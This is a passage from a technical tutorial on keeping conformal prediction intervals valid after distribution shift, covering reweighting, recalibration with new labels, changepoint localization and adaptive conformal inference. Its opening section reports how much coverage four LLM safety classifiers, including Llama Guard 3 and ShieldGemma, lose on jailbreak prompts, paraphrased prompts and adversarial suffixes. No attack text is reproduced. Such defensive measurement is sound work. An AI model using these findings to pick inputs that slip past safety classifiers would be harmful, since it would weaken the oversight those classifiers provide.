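Leong tested weighting on the four safety classifiers from the detection trial. For each classifier, Leong used 300 harmless prompts for calibration and 200 prompts from each of three altered collections for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. Leong estimated the density ratio with a logistic regression on the classifier's embeddings, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and limited all weights to between 0.1 and 10.

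Each cell in this table gives the percentage points of coverage that the shift cost, the points that weighting regained, and the effective sample size:

| Classifier | Jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased prompts | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 lost, 16.0 regained, 88 | 51.5 lost, 39.0 regained, 46 | 32.5 lost, 2.0 regained, 206 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 lost, 2.0 regained, 300 | 51.5 lost, 0.5 regained, 300 | 2.0 gained, no change, 300 |
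| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 lost, 2.0 regained, 300 | 71.5 lost, 1.5 regained, 300 | 26.0 lost, 10.0 regained, 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 lost, 7.5 regained, 300 | 72.5 lost, 0.5 regained, 300 | 44.5 lost, 6.0 regained, 300 |

For three of the four classifiers, reweighting failed despite an effective sample size of 300 out of 300. With so many dimensions and so few prompts, the logistic regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so every weight fell to the floor of 0.1. Equal weights maximize the effective sample size but leave the calibration scores as they were. An operator should therefore check how many weights are at their limits as well as the effective sample size.

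Some of the small gains in the table come from a shortcut in the formula. Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its estimated density ratio. With 300 calibration scores, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 271st smallest, a quantile level of 90.3%. If every calibration weight is 0.1, the calibration prompts weigh 30 in total, and the new prompt brings this to 31. The weights up to the cutoff must then add up to 90% of 31, or 27.9, which takes 279 scores and raises the quantile level to 93.0%. The cutoff goes up even though equal weights contain no information about the shift. If the new prompt had also had a weight of 0.1, the level would have stayed at 90.3%.

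The shortcut also hides the failure. The logistic regression identified new prompts as confidently as it identified old ones, so the estimated weight of a new prompt would have been at the upper limit of 10. Because 10 is far more than a ninth of 30, the method of Tibshirani and colleagues would have returned both labels for every such prompt. The operator would at least have seen that the calibration set provided no information about the new traffic.

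Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to 32 dimensions, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Because the weights now differed from one another, the effective sample size fell from 300 to 19.6 for Llama Guard 3 and to 85 for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 dimensions both classifiers' did. Leong did not test whether the reduction restores coverage on the other two collections. Llama Guard 3's effective sample was also only about 20 prompts, so its coverage could easily have been several points higher or lower with other calibration prompts.

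These gains may not reflect a successful correction for covariate shift. All the calibration prompts had the label "harmless" and all the shifted ones "harmful", so the labels changed along with the inputs. Even after weighting, the scores of harmless prompts are a poor guide to how badly the correct label will fit a harmful prompt. Leong also didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. With only two labels, a set that contains both is always right, so a higher cutoff could raise coverage by returning both labels more often. DeBERTa's coverage on the jailbreak prompts rose to 98.5%, well above its 91% before the shift, which fits this explanation.

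Reducing the dimensions can also make the weights wrong. Weights based on a summary of the input are correct only if the scores have the same distribution as before for each value of that summary, and principal component analysis may discard something that affects the scores. Using knowledge of what caused the shift is safer. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if only one variable's distribution has changed, and the other inputs have the same distribution as before given that variable, the density ratio depends on that variable alone. For example, if only the hospital's age mix has changed, the share of older patients is enough to compute the weights, however many other measurements the model uses.

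### Abstention in the engineering benchmark

Lawal and colleagues gave each new point its own estimated weight, so the method could abstain by returning an infinite interval. In the milder of their shifts, old and new inputs covered the same range, but the new ones were concentrated at one end. With a coverage target of 95%, the method abstained on 76% of points in a dataset on yacht hull resistance, 54% in one on building heating and 26% in one on concrete strength. The effective sample sizes for these datasets were 7, 12 and 38. The other four datasets had effective sample sizes of at least 125, and the method abstained on at most 1% of their points.

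Better estimates of the density ratio would not have helped. On six of the datasets, Lawal and colleagues knew the true ratio because they had created the shift. The method abstained on an average of 28% of points with the true weights and 26% with estimated weights. It abstained because the shift itself made the effective samples small. For a 95% target, even equally weighted data need at least 19 calibration points to give a finite interval.

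On the points it answered, the weighted method averaged 95% coverage over these six datasets, with 92% in the worst group. The same model without weights answered every point, and its coverage was 91% on average and 83% in the worst group. Part of the weighted method's advantage may come from skipping the hardest cases.

When the new inputs lay entirely beyond the old range, the weighted method abstained on 98% of points on average. Abstaining was right because no calibration point resembles the new inputs. The answers it did give were not necessarily reliable. On the concrete data, it answered only 3% of points, about eight per run, and its intervals contained the true strength for just 67% of them.

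### Choosing the weights directly

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) weights the calibration inputs to match the new inputs as closely as possible, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, instead of estimating the density ratio. To keep a few points from dominating the cutoff, it limits how large any weight can be (30 in the experiments). The average weight must also stay close to 1.

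They prove a bound on the coverage error that has two terms. One depends on the remaining difference between the weighted and new inputs, and the other shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size (ESS). The bound helps explain why both quantities matter, but it is too loose to serve as a guarantee in practice. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 6.2/√ESS. Even if the inputs matched perfectly, an effective sample of 300 would allow an error of 36 percentage points, and reducing this to five points would require an effective sample of about 15,500.

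Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in which a neural network predicts a property of a molecule, such as whether it is toxic. They created a severe shift by using the 15% of molecules farthest from the average structure as test data. This table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over targets from 50% to 90%:

| Task | No weights | Logistic regression weights | KMM-CP | Selective KMM-CP |
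|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Entry into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

KMM-CP reduced the coverage gap on every task. Logistic regression weights reduced it on four, but on the HIV task coverage was worse with them than without any weights. No method came close to restoring coverage on the BBB-Martins task.

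The selective version of KMM-CP also chooses which new molecules to make predictions for, favouring those that resemble the calibration data, and it kept half of them. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that it reduces the average gap by 55% compared with an earlier method, which estimates the two densities separately from an eight-dimensional summary of each molecule. But the earlier method made predictions for every molecule, and the version of KMM-CP that does the same reduces the gap by only 19%. The selective version is useful to a chemist who can send the other half to a laboratory, but its coverage applies only to the molecules it keeps.

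### Calibrating on the model's own labels

Pseudo-calibration replaces the missing labels with the model's predicted labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this approach. In its simplest form for a classifier, the operator treats the model's most probable label for each new input as the true one, computes that label's score, and sets the cutoff at the 90th percentile of these scores.

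If a label's score is one minus its probability, this procedure gives an empty prediction set for the 10% of inputs whose most probable label scores above the cutoff, because every other label scores at least as high. Coverage is therefore at most 90%, and it reaches 90% only if every non-empty set contains the true label. Coverage is also at least 90% minus the model's error rate, because every non-empty set contains the model's most probable label, which is the true one whenever the model is right. If the model is wrong on 25% of the new inputs, coverage is between 65% and 90%. The operator could raise the cutoff to compensate, but choosing how far to raise it requires knowing the error rate after the shift, which the operator can't determine from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

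Drawing each label at random from the model's predicted probabilities avoids the bias towards confident labels. This works if the probabilities are still correct for the new inputs. In the running example, a model that predicts a standard deviation of 1 would generate residuals with that same standard deviation, so the cutoff would stay at 1.645 and coverage at 72.7%, however many new inputs the operator used.

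### Did only the inputs change?

Weighting, double robustness and KMM-CP all assume that the distribution of labels at each input hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues note that this assumption can't be tested without some additional condition, so an alarm that monitors only inputs can't confirm it.

If noise has grown at every input but the input distribution has not changed, the true density ratio is 1 everywhere. Even perfect weights then leave the cutoff at 1.645, so coverage remains at 72.7%. The effective sample size would be at its maximum, and no abstention would warn the operator.

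A combination of the two shifts is harder to recognise, because the weights do change the cutoff. Suppose the inputs move to a region where the standard deviation was already 1.5 before the shift, and an ageing sensor raises it to 1.65. Correct weights raise the cutoff from 1.645 to about 2.467, as they would for a pure covariate shift. The inputs, weights and effective sample size are the same as with a sound sensor, but coverage is 86.5% instead of 90%.

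## Recalibrating with new labels and checking the result

With new labels, the operator can repair the cutoff without knowing what kind of shift occurred, because scores computed from recent true labels already reflect any change in the inputs, the noise or both. The operator can repeat the pre-deployment calibration with n new scores. It is hard to get n scores that are a fair sample of the new distribution, because labels are scarce just after a shift, the operator doesn't know exactly when the shift began, and an alarm tends to go off when recent scores happen to be unusual.

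### A cutoff from a handful of labels

With a 90% target, nine labels are enough to give a finite cutoff, which is the largest of the nine scores. However, coverage varies widely from one set of nine to the next. In the running example, the correct cutoff is 2.467, and the largest of nine new scores is between 1.82 and 3.78 in 80% of cases.

| New labels | Standard deviation of coverage | One calibration set in ten gives coverage below |
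|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 77.4% |
| 50 | 4.1 | 84.6% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 88.8% |

When the shift is large, recalibrating with even nine new labels is usually better than keeping the old cutoff. The old cutoff covers 72.7%, and the chance that a cutoff from nine new labels covers less is under 6%.

After a mild shift, recalibrating is less clearly helpful. If the standard deviation of the residuals has risen only to 1.1, the old cutoff still covers 86.5%, which is 3.5 points below the target. A new cutoff based on 50 labels misses the target by about 3.3 points on average, in either direction, and has an 18% chance of covering less than the old one. An operator in this position should collect a few hundred labels before changing the cutoff.

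If undercoverage is much worse than wide intervals, the operator can use a higher-ranked score. With 50 labels, the second-largest score gives at least 90% coverage for more than nine in ten calibration sets. In the running example, the resulting intervals are about 25% wider than necessary. Reaching 90% coverage this reliably takes at least 22 labels, because with 21, even the largest score gives less than 90% coverage for more than one in ten calibration sets.

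### When old scores stay in the window

When new labels are scarce, adding slightly older ones may bring in some from before the shift. If half the labels in a large window predate the shift, the cutoff is the 90th percentile of an equal mixture of the old and new score distributions. In the running example, that cutoff is 2.09, and coverage on new points is 83.7%.

| Share of old scores in the window | Cutoff | Coverage on new points | Lowest possible coverage, for any shift |
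|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.47 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 2.40 | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 2.33 | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 2.09 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 1.73 | 75.1% | 0% |

The last column can be computed without knowing either distribution. A tenth of the scores in the window lie above the cutoff. If half of the window is new, then even if all the scores above the cutoff are new, they make up at most 20% of the new scores. In general, the miss rate on new points is at most the target miss rate divided by the share of the window that is new. This bound ignores sampling error, which can push the miss rate higher.

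A few old labels in the recalibration window do little harm, but a fixed-length window contains many of them right after the shift is detected, when the operator wants to recalibrate. In the running example, the Simple Jumper's CUSUM takes roughly 125 labels to detect the shift. If the operator then recalibrates on the last 1,000 labels, about 875 of them are old, and coverage rises only from 72.7% to about 76%. Coverage doesn't reach 88% until the window contains 800 new labels.

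### The labels that raised the alarm

The operator could instead keep only the most recent scores, the ones that led to the alarm. But these scores are a biased sample of what comes next, because an alarm goes off when scores look unusual. This bias is easiest to calculate for a false alarm.

Recalibrating on the same labels that raised a false alarm makes the intervals too wide. Suppose the distribution has not changed, the true miss rate is 10%, and the rule raises an alarm at ten or more misses in 50 labels. It gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time, and the 50 labels then contain 10.6 misses on average, a miss rate of 21%. If the operator recalibrates on these labels, the new cutoff is the 46th smallest score, or the fifth largest. Each miss has a score drawn at random from the top tenth of the score distribution, so with m misses, the share of future scores above the cutoff is 10% × 5/(m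 + 1) on average. That share is 4.5% for ten misses and 4.3% when averaged over all the miss counts that raise the alarm. The recalibrated predictor therefore covers 95.7% of new points on average, with intervals about 23% wider than before.

The bias is more dangerous for an alarm triggered by falling scores. An operator who wants to know when intervals have become needlessly wide might recalibrate after 50 labels in a row without a miss. If coverage is still 90%, a set of 50 labels will contain no misses 0.5% of the time. All 50 scores then come from the lowest 90% of the distribution, so the 46th smallest, which becomes the new threshold, covers only 81% of new points on average.

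After a large, real shift, the bias almost disappears. A miss rate of 27.3% produces ten or more misses about nine times in ten, so requiring an alarm hardly changes the sample, and coverage after recalibration is only about half a percentage point too high. But the operator doesn't know whether such a shift caused the alarm. Sequential detectors also set the sample's starting point. CUSUM, for example, selects the stretch of scores that looks most unlike the old ones.

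### Waiting for clean labels

Labels that come after the alarm avoid this bias. The alarm depends only on the scores up to that moment, so if scores are independent, it doesn't affect the later ones. If the shift is also complete, the later scores all come from the new distribution. A cutoff based on the next n of them then has the full conformal guarantee, and its training-conditional coverage follows the usual Beta distribution. The same is true after a false alarm, when the new scores come from the old distribution. The operator should fix n in advance, because stopping when the cutoff looks reasonable would reintroduce selection bias.

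The guarantee does not hold if the distribution is still shifting. If noise keeps growing while the operator collects labels, the cutoff will be out of date by the time the operator uses it.

Waiting for more labels also means more misses. If every prediction is labeled immediately, the old cutoff produces about 17 excess misses by the time the operator has 100 labels, and 173 by 1,000. If only one prediction in twenty is labeled, these figures are 20 times higher. After a false alarm, the operator replaces a cutoff based on 1,000 scores with one based on perhaps 100, which triples the standard deviation of coverage for no benefit.

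Liang and colleagues deal with the wait by updating the cutoff in stages. After an alarm, their method, DriftOCP, keeps the old cutoff for the first three predictions. It then computes a new cutoff from only those three scores and uses it for the next nine predictions. It computes the cutoff for the next 27 from only those nine scores, and so on, with each round three times as long as the last. None of the new cutoffs use scores from before the alarm.

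Coverage can fall well short of 90% in DriftOCP's early rounds, because the method picks the cutoff whose miss rate on the previous round is closest to 10%, without the small correction that conformal prediction adds for sample size. If it takes the lowest cutoff that qualifies, expected coverage is 75% after three scores, 80% after nine, 86% after 27 and 89% after 81. Leaving out the correction does keep the sets finite, even with only three scores.

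Liang and colleagues assume independent data and a score function trained on separate data. They measure performance by regret, the expected absolute gap between coverage and 90%, summed over all predictions. With N abrupt shifts over T predictions, they prove that no method can keep regret below the order of √((N + 1)T) in the worst case, and that DriftOCP matches this up to logarithmic factors. By a rough calculation, even a predictor that knew the exact moment of the shift and recalibrated after every label would have a regret of about 15 over the next 1,000 predictions. Keeping the old cutoff in the running example would give a regret of 173.

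The theorem's alarm levels, however, are too high to be of much practical use. DriftOCP looks at every recent stretch of labels and divides the excess or shortage of misses by the square root of the stretch's length. Under the theorem, it raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds 24√ln(4t), where t is the time at which the current round began. At t = 10,000 the level is 78, and if coverage fell to 72.7%, it would take about 200,000 labels to reach it. An operator would have to find a lower level by simulation.

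### Finding out when the shift began

Discarding every label from before the alarm wastes data if many of them already come from the new distribution. Knowing when the shift began would let the operator keep those labels and identify which past predictions to review. The start date may also help identify a cause, such as a new sensor or a change of supplier.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of possible start times for the shift after any detector has raised an alarm. If the alarm is real, the set contains the true start time with a chosen probability, say 90%. They prove that no method can guarantee this without the condition that the alarm is real if the detector has a finite average run length. Such a detector will sometimes raise its alarm before the shift, and no set of past times can then contain the start.

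The condition matters in practice. In one of their simulations, the shift came after 499 observations, and a sensitive detector often went off before it. The sets contained the true start time for 90% of the alarms that came after the shift, but for 55% of all alarms.

To use the 2025 method, the operator must either know the pre-shift distribution or specify a class of possible distributions in which one member makes early false alarms most likely at every point in time. The pre-shift and post-shift classes must not overlap. An operator with 1,000 calibration scores has a good estimate of the pre-shift distribution but doesn't know it exactly, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

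Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, remove this requirement. They need only exchangeability among the observations before the shift and among those after it. The method tests each time t up to the alarm as a possible start:

1. Run a conformal test martingale forwards from t to the alarm. If the shift began at t, all these scores are new and the bets are fair. If it began later, the stretch starts with old scores and ends with new ones, so the capital tends to grow.
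2. Run a second martingale backwards from t − 1 towards the first observation. If the shift began at t, all these scores are old. If it began earlier, the martingale meets new scores first and old ones afterwards, and again tends to grow.
3. Reject t if either capital ever exceeds 1/(α × r), where r is the probability that the detector would have got as far as t without a false alarm.
4. Keep every t that remains.

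When the alarm is real, each martingale wrongly rejects the true start of the shift with probability at most α, so with α = 5% the set contains the true start at least 90% of the time. The factor r is the probability that the detector reaches the true start without a false alarm. Ville's inequality limits each martingale's overall chance of a wrong rejection to α × r, and dividing by r gives a limit of α among the cases with no earlier false alarm.

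If the detector uses conformal p-values, r is the same for every dataset, and the operator can estimate it by simulation with random numbers. Late shifts are harder to locate because r raises the level for rejecting a candidate. For example, if a detector has an average run length of 10,000 and raises false alarms at a steady rate, r is about 0.37 after 10,000 observations, and the level rises from 20 to 54.

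The sets can be small when the shift is obvious. Saha and Ramdas used scores from a trained classifier on a single stream of handwritten digits that changed from threes to sevens at image 400, and the 90% set ran from 395 to 400. On a single stream with a fifth of each digit mixed into the other part, it ran from 396 to 407. In an experiment with absolute residuals as scores, white wines changed to red at position 400, and Saha and Ramdas could certify the first 386 wines as white with 90% confidence. They computed only the forward half here, which an operator can use to decide which old predictions to trust but not which labels are new enough for recalibration.

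The operator needs the backward half for recalibration. If the alarm is real, then with probability at least 1 − α, every observation after the latest candidate time not rejected by the backward test comes from after the shift. Saha and Ramdas suggest using these observations to recalibrate or retrain. In the running example the saving would be modest. The backward martingale's log capital grows by at most about 0.074 for every new score in its reference set, however many old scores follow, and it must grow by 3 to reject a candidate at the 5% level. The test therefore usually can't reject times less than about 40 labels after the true start. If the alarm comes after 125 labels, at most about 85 can be certified as new.

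As Saha and Ramdas pointed out in 2025, both ends of this stretch depend on the data, because the alarm fixes one and the confidence set fixes the other. The scores in it are very probably new, but they are also the scores that triggered the alarm, so a cutoff based on them has no coverage guarantee. Saha and Ramdas solve the corresponding problem for estimating a parameter by computing a separate confidence interval for every start time in the set, each valid at all stopping times, and taking their union. The same approach should work for the 90th percentile of independent scores, with the operator using the largest upper limit as the cutoff. This cutoff would be cautious, especially after a quick alarm, which leaves fewer labels to narrow the intervals.

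Vovk and colleagues suggested a simpler approach in 2021 but didn't develop it. The operator runs a martingale backwards from the most recent data and stops when it detects a loss of exchangeability. The data processed so far become the new training set. A martingale takes time to react when run backwards too, so the new training set will include some old data. In the running example, with 125 new scores, the martingale would need roughly 60 old ones to reach a capital of 20. About a third of the window would then be old, and coverage would be about 86%. Dropping the oldest part of the window would help, but the operator would have to guess how much to drop.

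Other methods locate a shift in a dataset of fixed size. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, give a confidence set for the location of a single change, assuming only that the data are exchangeable before it and after it. They also show that any distribution-free method for this problem is a version of theirs. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) analyses the size of such sets, which the first paper on the subject had left open. These methods are not valid for data that end at an alarm, because the alarm determines the number of observations and, given that number, the observations on each side of the shift are no longer exchangeable. The methods are suitable for a review at a date chosen in advance, such as the end of each quarter, whether or not there has been an alarm.

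Locating the shift is more useful for finding its cause and reviewing past predictions than for setting the new cutoff. If labels keep arriving, calibrating on those that come after the alarm is simpler and safer.

### Why a quiet monitor proves little

The monitor, a conformal test martingale, tests whether the score distribution is still changing. If the operator restarts it after recalibration with post-shift scores as the reference, it will stay quiet whether the new cutoff is right or wrong. With the half-contaminated cutoff of 2.09, the predictor could keep covering 84% indefinitely without an alarm.

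If the operator leaves the old monitor running, it may raise no alarm because the new scores have come to dominate the reference set, as happened with the red wines.

Monitoring the coverage record is better, but it can miss a moderate loss of coverage. The contaminated cutoff gives a miss rate of 16.3%. At that rate, the e-detector that tolerates a miss rate of 12% and bets on 25% loses about 1.4% of its capital per label on average, so it would rarely raise an alarm.

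The operator has to reverse the burden of proof. An alarm requires evidence that coverage is bad, while a check of recovery should require evidence that it is good. No finite sample can prove that coverage is at least 90% if it is exactly 90%, so the operator chooses a floor slightly below the target, such as 88%, and tests the hypothesis that coverage is at or below that floor. If c₀ is the floor and c₁ the true coverage, the number of fresh labels required for a 5% error rate and 80% power is approximately

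n = ((1.645√(c₀(1 − c₀)) + 0.842√(c₁(1 − c₁))) / (c₁ − c₀))²

| Floor | Labels if true coverage is 90% | Labels if true coverage is 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 55 |
| 85% | 280 | 140 |
| 88% | 1,550 | 360 |
| 89% | 5,900 | 610 |

With 1,550 labels and a coverage floor of 88%, the recalibrated predictor passes if its prediction sets miss at most 164 of the labels. This check needs more labels than most operators would use to recalibrate.

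The second column shows a way to reduce the number of labels needed for the check. In the running example, raising coverage from 90% to 92% cuts that number by more than three quarters and makes the intervals only 6% wider.

The 80% power assumes that true coverage is exactly 90%, but sampling error in the new cutoff can move it away from 90%. With 1,000 calibration labels, the chance of passing falls to about 70%. With 100 calibration labels, true coverage is below 88% more than a fifth of the time, and in those cases the predictor should fail the check.

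The check must use a random sample of labels that played no part in setting the cutoff. About 90% of the calibration scores are at or below the cutoff by construction, even if half of the calibration labels are old. If the predictor fails the check, the operator can use that sample to set a better cutoff but then needs another fresh sample to check it.

An operator who wants to check the result after every label can use a betting test of the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least 12%. The test bets that the miss rate is 10%, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it by 0.833 after each miss and by 1.023 after each hit. If the miss rate is 12% or more, the bets are fair or losing, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 takes about 1,500 labels if the true miss rate is 10%, and about 490 if it is 8%.

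### Wide sets and neglected groups

Very wide sets pass any coverage check, so the operator should report the size of the sets next to their coverage. In the running example, correct intervals are 50% wider than before the shift because the noise has grown by half, and recalibration cannot undo that widening. A cutoff that covers 97% would make them a further 32% wider and pass the check more easily than the correct cutoff. The operator can detect this problem from the scores in the check, because their 90th percentile will be well below the cutoff.

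Recalibration can also restore overall coverage while leaving some inputs under-covered. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise has risen from 1 to 1.5 in half of the inputs and is still 1 in the other half. A cutoff of 2.09, based entirely on new labels, gives 90% coverage overall, but it covers 96% of the unchanged half and 84% of the noisier half. Separate cutoffs of 1.645 and 2.467 would give each half 90% coverage if the operator can tell the halves apart, but each cutoff needs its own calibration labels.

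Each group also needs its own check. A group that makes up a tenth of the traffic supplies about 155 of the 1,550 labels. If the group's true coverage is 90%, 155 labels are enough to show with 80% power that coverage is above 83%, but not that it is above 88%. Requiring every group to pass doesn't raise the chance of wrongly approving a predictor with a bad group, so the 5% level needs no correction, but it does make passing harder. If ten groups each independently have an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. The operator should choose in advance a few groups where losing coverage would matter most, and sample them more heavily.

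Even passing every check applies only to the period that supplied the labels. Today's labels have the same distribution whether or not a shift comes tomorrow, so no test of them can predict it. The Italian air sensor's autumn readings, for example, did not indicate that coverage would drop that winter. The monitor therefore has to restart as soon as the new cutoff is in use, with post-shift scores as its reference.

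### From shift to verified recovery

Here is the whole sequence for the running example, with 200 predictions a day and a detector that takes 125 labels to react:

1. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, and coverage drops to 72.7%. After 125 new labels, the alarm goes off.
2. To confirm the shift, the operator takes the next 50 labels and looks for ten or more misses.
3. The fifth largest of these 50 scores becomes a provisional cutoff. The operator acts only if there are at least ten misses, so these labels are slightly selected too, but the bias is towards wider intervals. Coverage is now about 90%, give or take four points.
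4. The next 1,000 labels provide the final cutoff, which should be close to 2.467.
5. The next 1,550 labels are for the check, with a floor of 88%.

The next table shows how long this takes in three situations. The last row counts misses beyond the accepted 10% until the provisional cutoff comes into use.

| Step | Labels since the shift | Every label, at once | Every label, 30 days late | One label in 20, at once |
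|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 125 | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 13 |
| Provisional cutoff | 175 | Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 18 |
| Final cutoff | 1,175 | Day 6 | Day 36 | Day 118 |
| End of the check | 2,725 | Day 14 | Day 44 | Day 273 |
| Excess misses | | 30 | 1,070 | 610 |

In the first situation, the provisional cutoff is based on labels from a single afternoon. If errors differ between weekdays and weekends, the operator should spread the final calibration and the check over whole weeks, even though the labels would be available sooner.

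When only one prediction in 20 gets a label, the nine-month plan is too slow, but the operator can save most of that time by accepting wider intervals. After the 50 confirming labels, the operator collects 100 more and sets the threshold at the sixth largest score instead of the tenth largest. Average coverage is then 94%, and at least nine calibration sets in ten give 90% or more. At 94% coverage, a check against the 88% floor needs only 150 labels, and the predictor passes if at most 11 are misses. It passes about seven times in ten, about as often as under the longer plan. The whole process takes 425 labels, or 43 days, and the intervals are about 15% wider than necessary. The operator can narrow them later as more labels arrive.

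When labels are 30 days late, the check ends on day 44, but its labels belong to predictions made between days 6 and 14. Stored scores let the operator test the new cutoff on those predictions, even though the old cutoff was in use at the time. The check does not cover the 30 days since then. If shifts come at random about once a year, there is an 8% chance that another has begun in that time.

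## Adjusting the predictor continuously instead of waiting for an alarm

The repairs described so far change the cutoff only after an alarm or a test result justifies it. An operator who receives labels steadily can instead correct the cutoff a little after every label, without deciding whether a shift has happened. Gibbs and Candès do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* by adjusting a single number.

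### The working error level

An ordinary predictor with a 90% target always uses the 90th percentile of its calibration scores. Adaptive conformal inference uses the 1 − αₜ quantile instead, where αₜ is a working error level that starts at the target miss rate α = 0.1. After each label the operator updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005, a hit raises the error level by 0.0005, which narrows the next set, and a miss lowers it by 0.0045, which widens the next set. One miss cancels nine hits, so the error level stays constant on average only when the miss rate is 10%.

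If the error level falls below 0, the set contains every label, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

### Why the average miss rate approaches the target

The proof makes no assumption about the data, which may drift, jump or even come from an adversary:

1. The error level never falls below −γ. A single update changes it by less than γ, and once it is below 0 the set contains every label, so the next prediction is a hit and the level rises. For the same reason it never exceeds 1 + γ.
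2. Add up all the updates over T predictions. The intermediate levels cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses) at t = T.
3. The left side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. Dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

For 1,000 predictions starting from an error level of 0.1, this bound is 0.181 at a step size of 0.005 and 0.019 at 0.05. The bound covers both directions, and almost all of the 0.181 is room for too few misses. For too many misses to accumulate, the error level has to fall, and from 0.1 it can fall by at most 0.105. At a step size of 0.005, the number of misses beyond the accepted 10% is therefore at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, however long the period, or 2.1 percentage points over 1,000 predictions. This limit is much tighter than the 0.181 bound, which even a miss rate of 27.3% over the whole period would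 satisfy.

The same cancellation gives the number of excess misses needed to adjust to a particular shift. In the running example, the correct cutoff after the shift is 2.467, and only 1.36% of the old scores exceed it. The error level therefore has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.0136, which takes 0.0864/0.005, or about 17, excess misses.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A predictor can satisfy this kind of guarantee without learning anything. Liang and colleagues describe a useless predictor that returns the set of all possible labels with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, which gives it exactly 90% coverage on any data.

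With a large enough step size, adaptive conformal inference can meet its coverage target using mostly uninformative sets. For a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 10, a hit raises the error level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, each successive block of ten predictions contains exactly one miss, and at least eight of the ten sets contain every label. Over 1,000 predictions, the bound on the gap between the actual and target miss rates is about 0.001, which is smaller than at any sensible step size.

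Coverage can also meet its target on average over time while being poor just after a shift. Suppose that after a shift every label has a score above the largest calibration score. At γ = 0.005, the predictor misses 23 times in a row before the error level drops below 0. After that, it mostly returns sets containing every class and misses about once in ten predictions, because no finite cutoff among the old scores is high enough. Something like this may explain the large sets Lee found on the supply-chain tasks, where adaptive conformal inference regained 48 to 72 points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but the sets on one of them grew to 74–89% of the 459 classes.

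A shift lowers coverage more when it follows a calm period. If the standard deviation in the running example first falls to 0.5 for a long time, the error level rises to 0.41 to keep the intervals from being too wide. When the standard deviation then jumps to 1.5, coverage falls to 42%, and the recovery takes about 80 excess misses instead of 17. An operator can limit this effect by capping the error level at, say, 0.1, and accepting wide intervals in calm periods.

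Average coverage can also mask regular variation. Suppose a predictor gets ten labels a day, and the standard deviation is 1 on weekdays and 1.5 at weekends. With a small step size, the cutoff can't follow changes that quick, so it settles near 1.9, which covers 94% of labels on weekdays and 80% at weekends.

### Choosing the step size

A large step size recovers quickly from a shift but makes the sets erratic the rest of the time. This table compares the two step sizes in the running example, assuming plenty of calibration scores:

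| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess misses after the shift | 17 | 2 |
| Labels until coverage averages 88% | about 200 | about 20 |
| Standard deviation of coverage without a shift | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Sets that contain every label, after the shift | about 1% | about 30% |

The last row comes from a rough calculation. After the shift, the right error level is only 0.0136. At γ = 0.05, a single miss lowers the level by 0.045, so most misses push it below zero. The intervals then alternate between infinite width and a width that is often too small.

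The third row doesn't improve with time, because a predictor with a constant step size keeps reacting to chance hits and misses no matter how many labels it receives.

Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off with a model in which the data depend on a hidden state that changes over time. Their bound on the squared coverage error is smallest when γ is the square root of twice the average change in the correct error level per step. If a shift like the one in the running example happens once every 10,000 labels, this gives γ = 0.004, and if it happens every 100 labels, γ = 0.04. Operators don't know the average change, but the formula still indicates the right order of magnitude for γ.

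Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. In one experiment, they predicted the daily volatility of stock prices, using a model and calibration scores from the last 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and presented the four on which a fixed error level failed most clearly, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over any two years differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in order of time zone. Coverage with a fixed level dropped whenever the predictions reached a new time zone, while the adaptive level kept it near 90%.

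The choice of score still mattered. For the stocks, the score was each error divided by the predicted volatility. Without this division, the scores grew and shrank with market volatility, and coverage swung much further from 90% even with the adaptive level.

### Late labels

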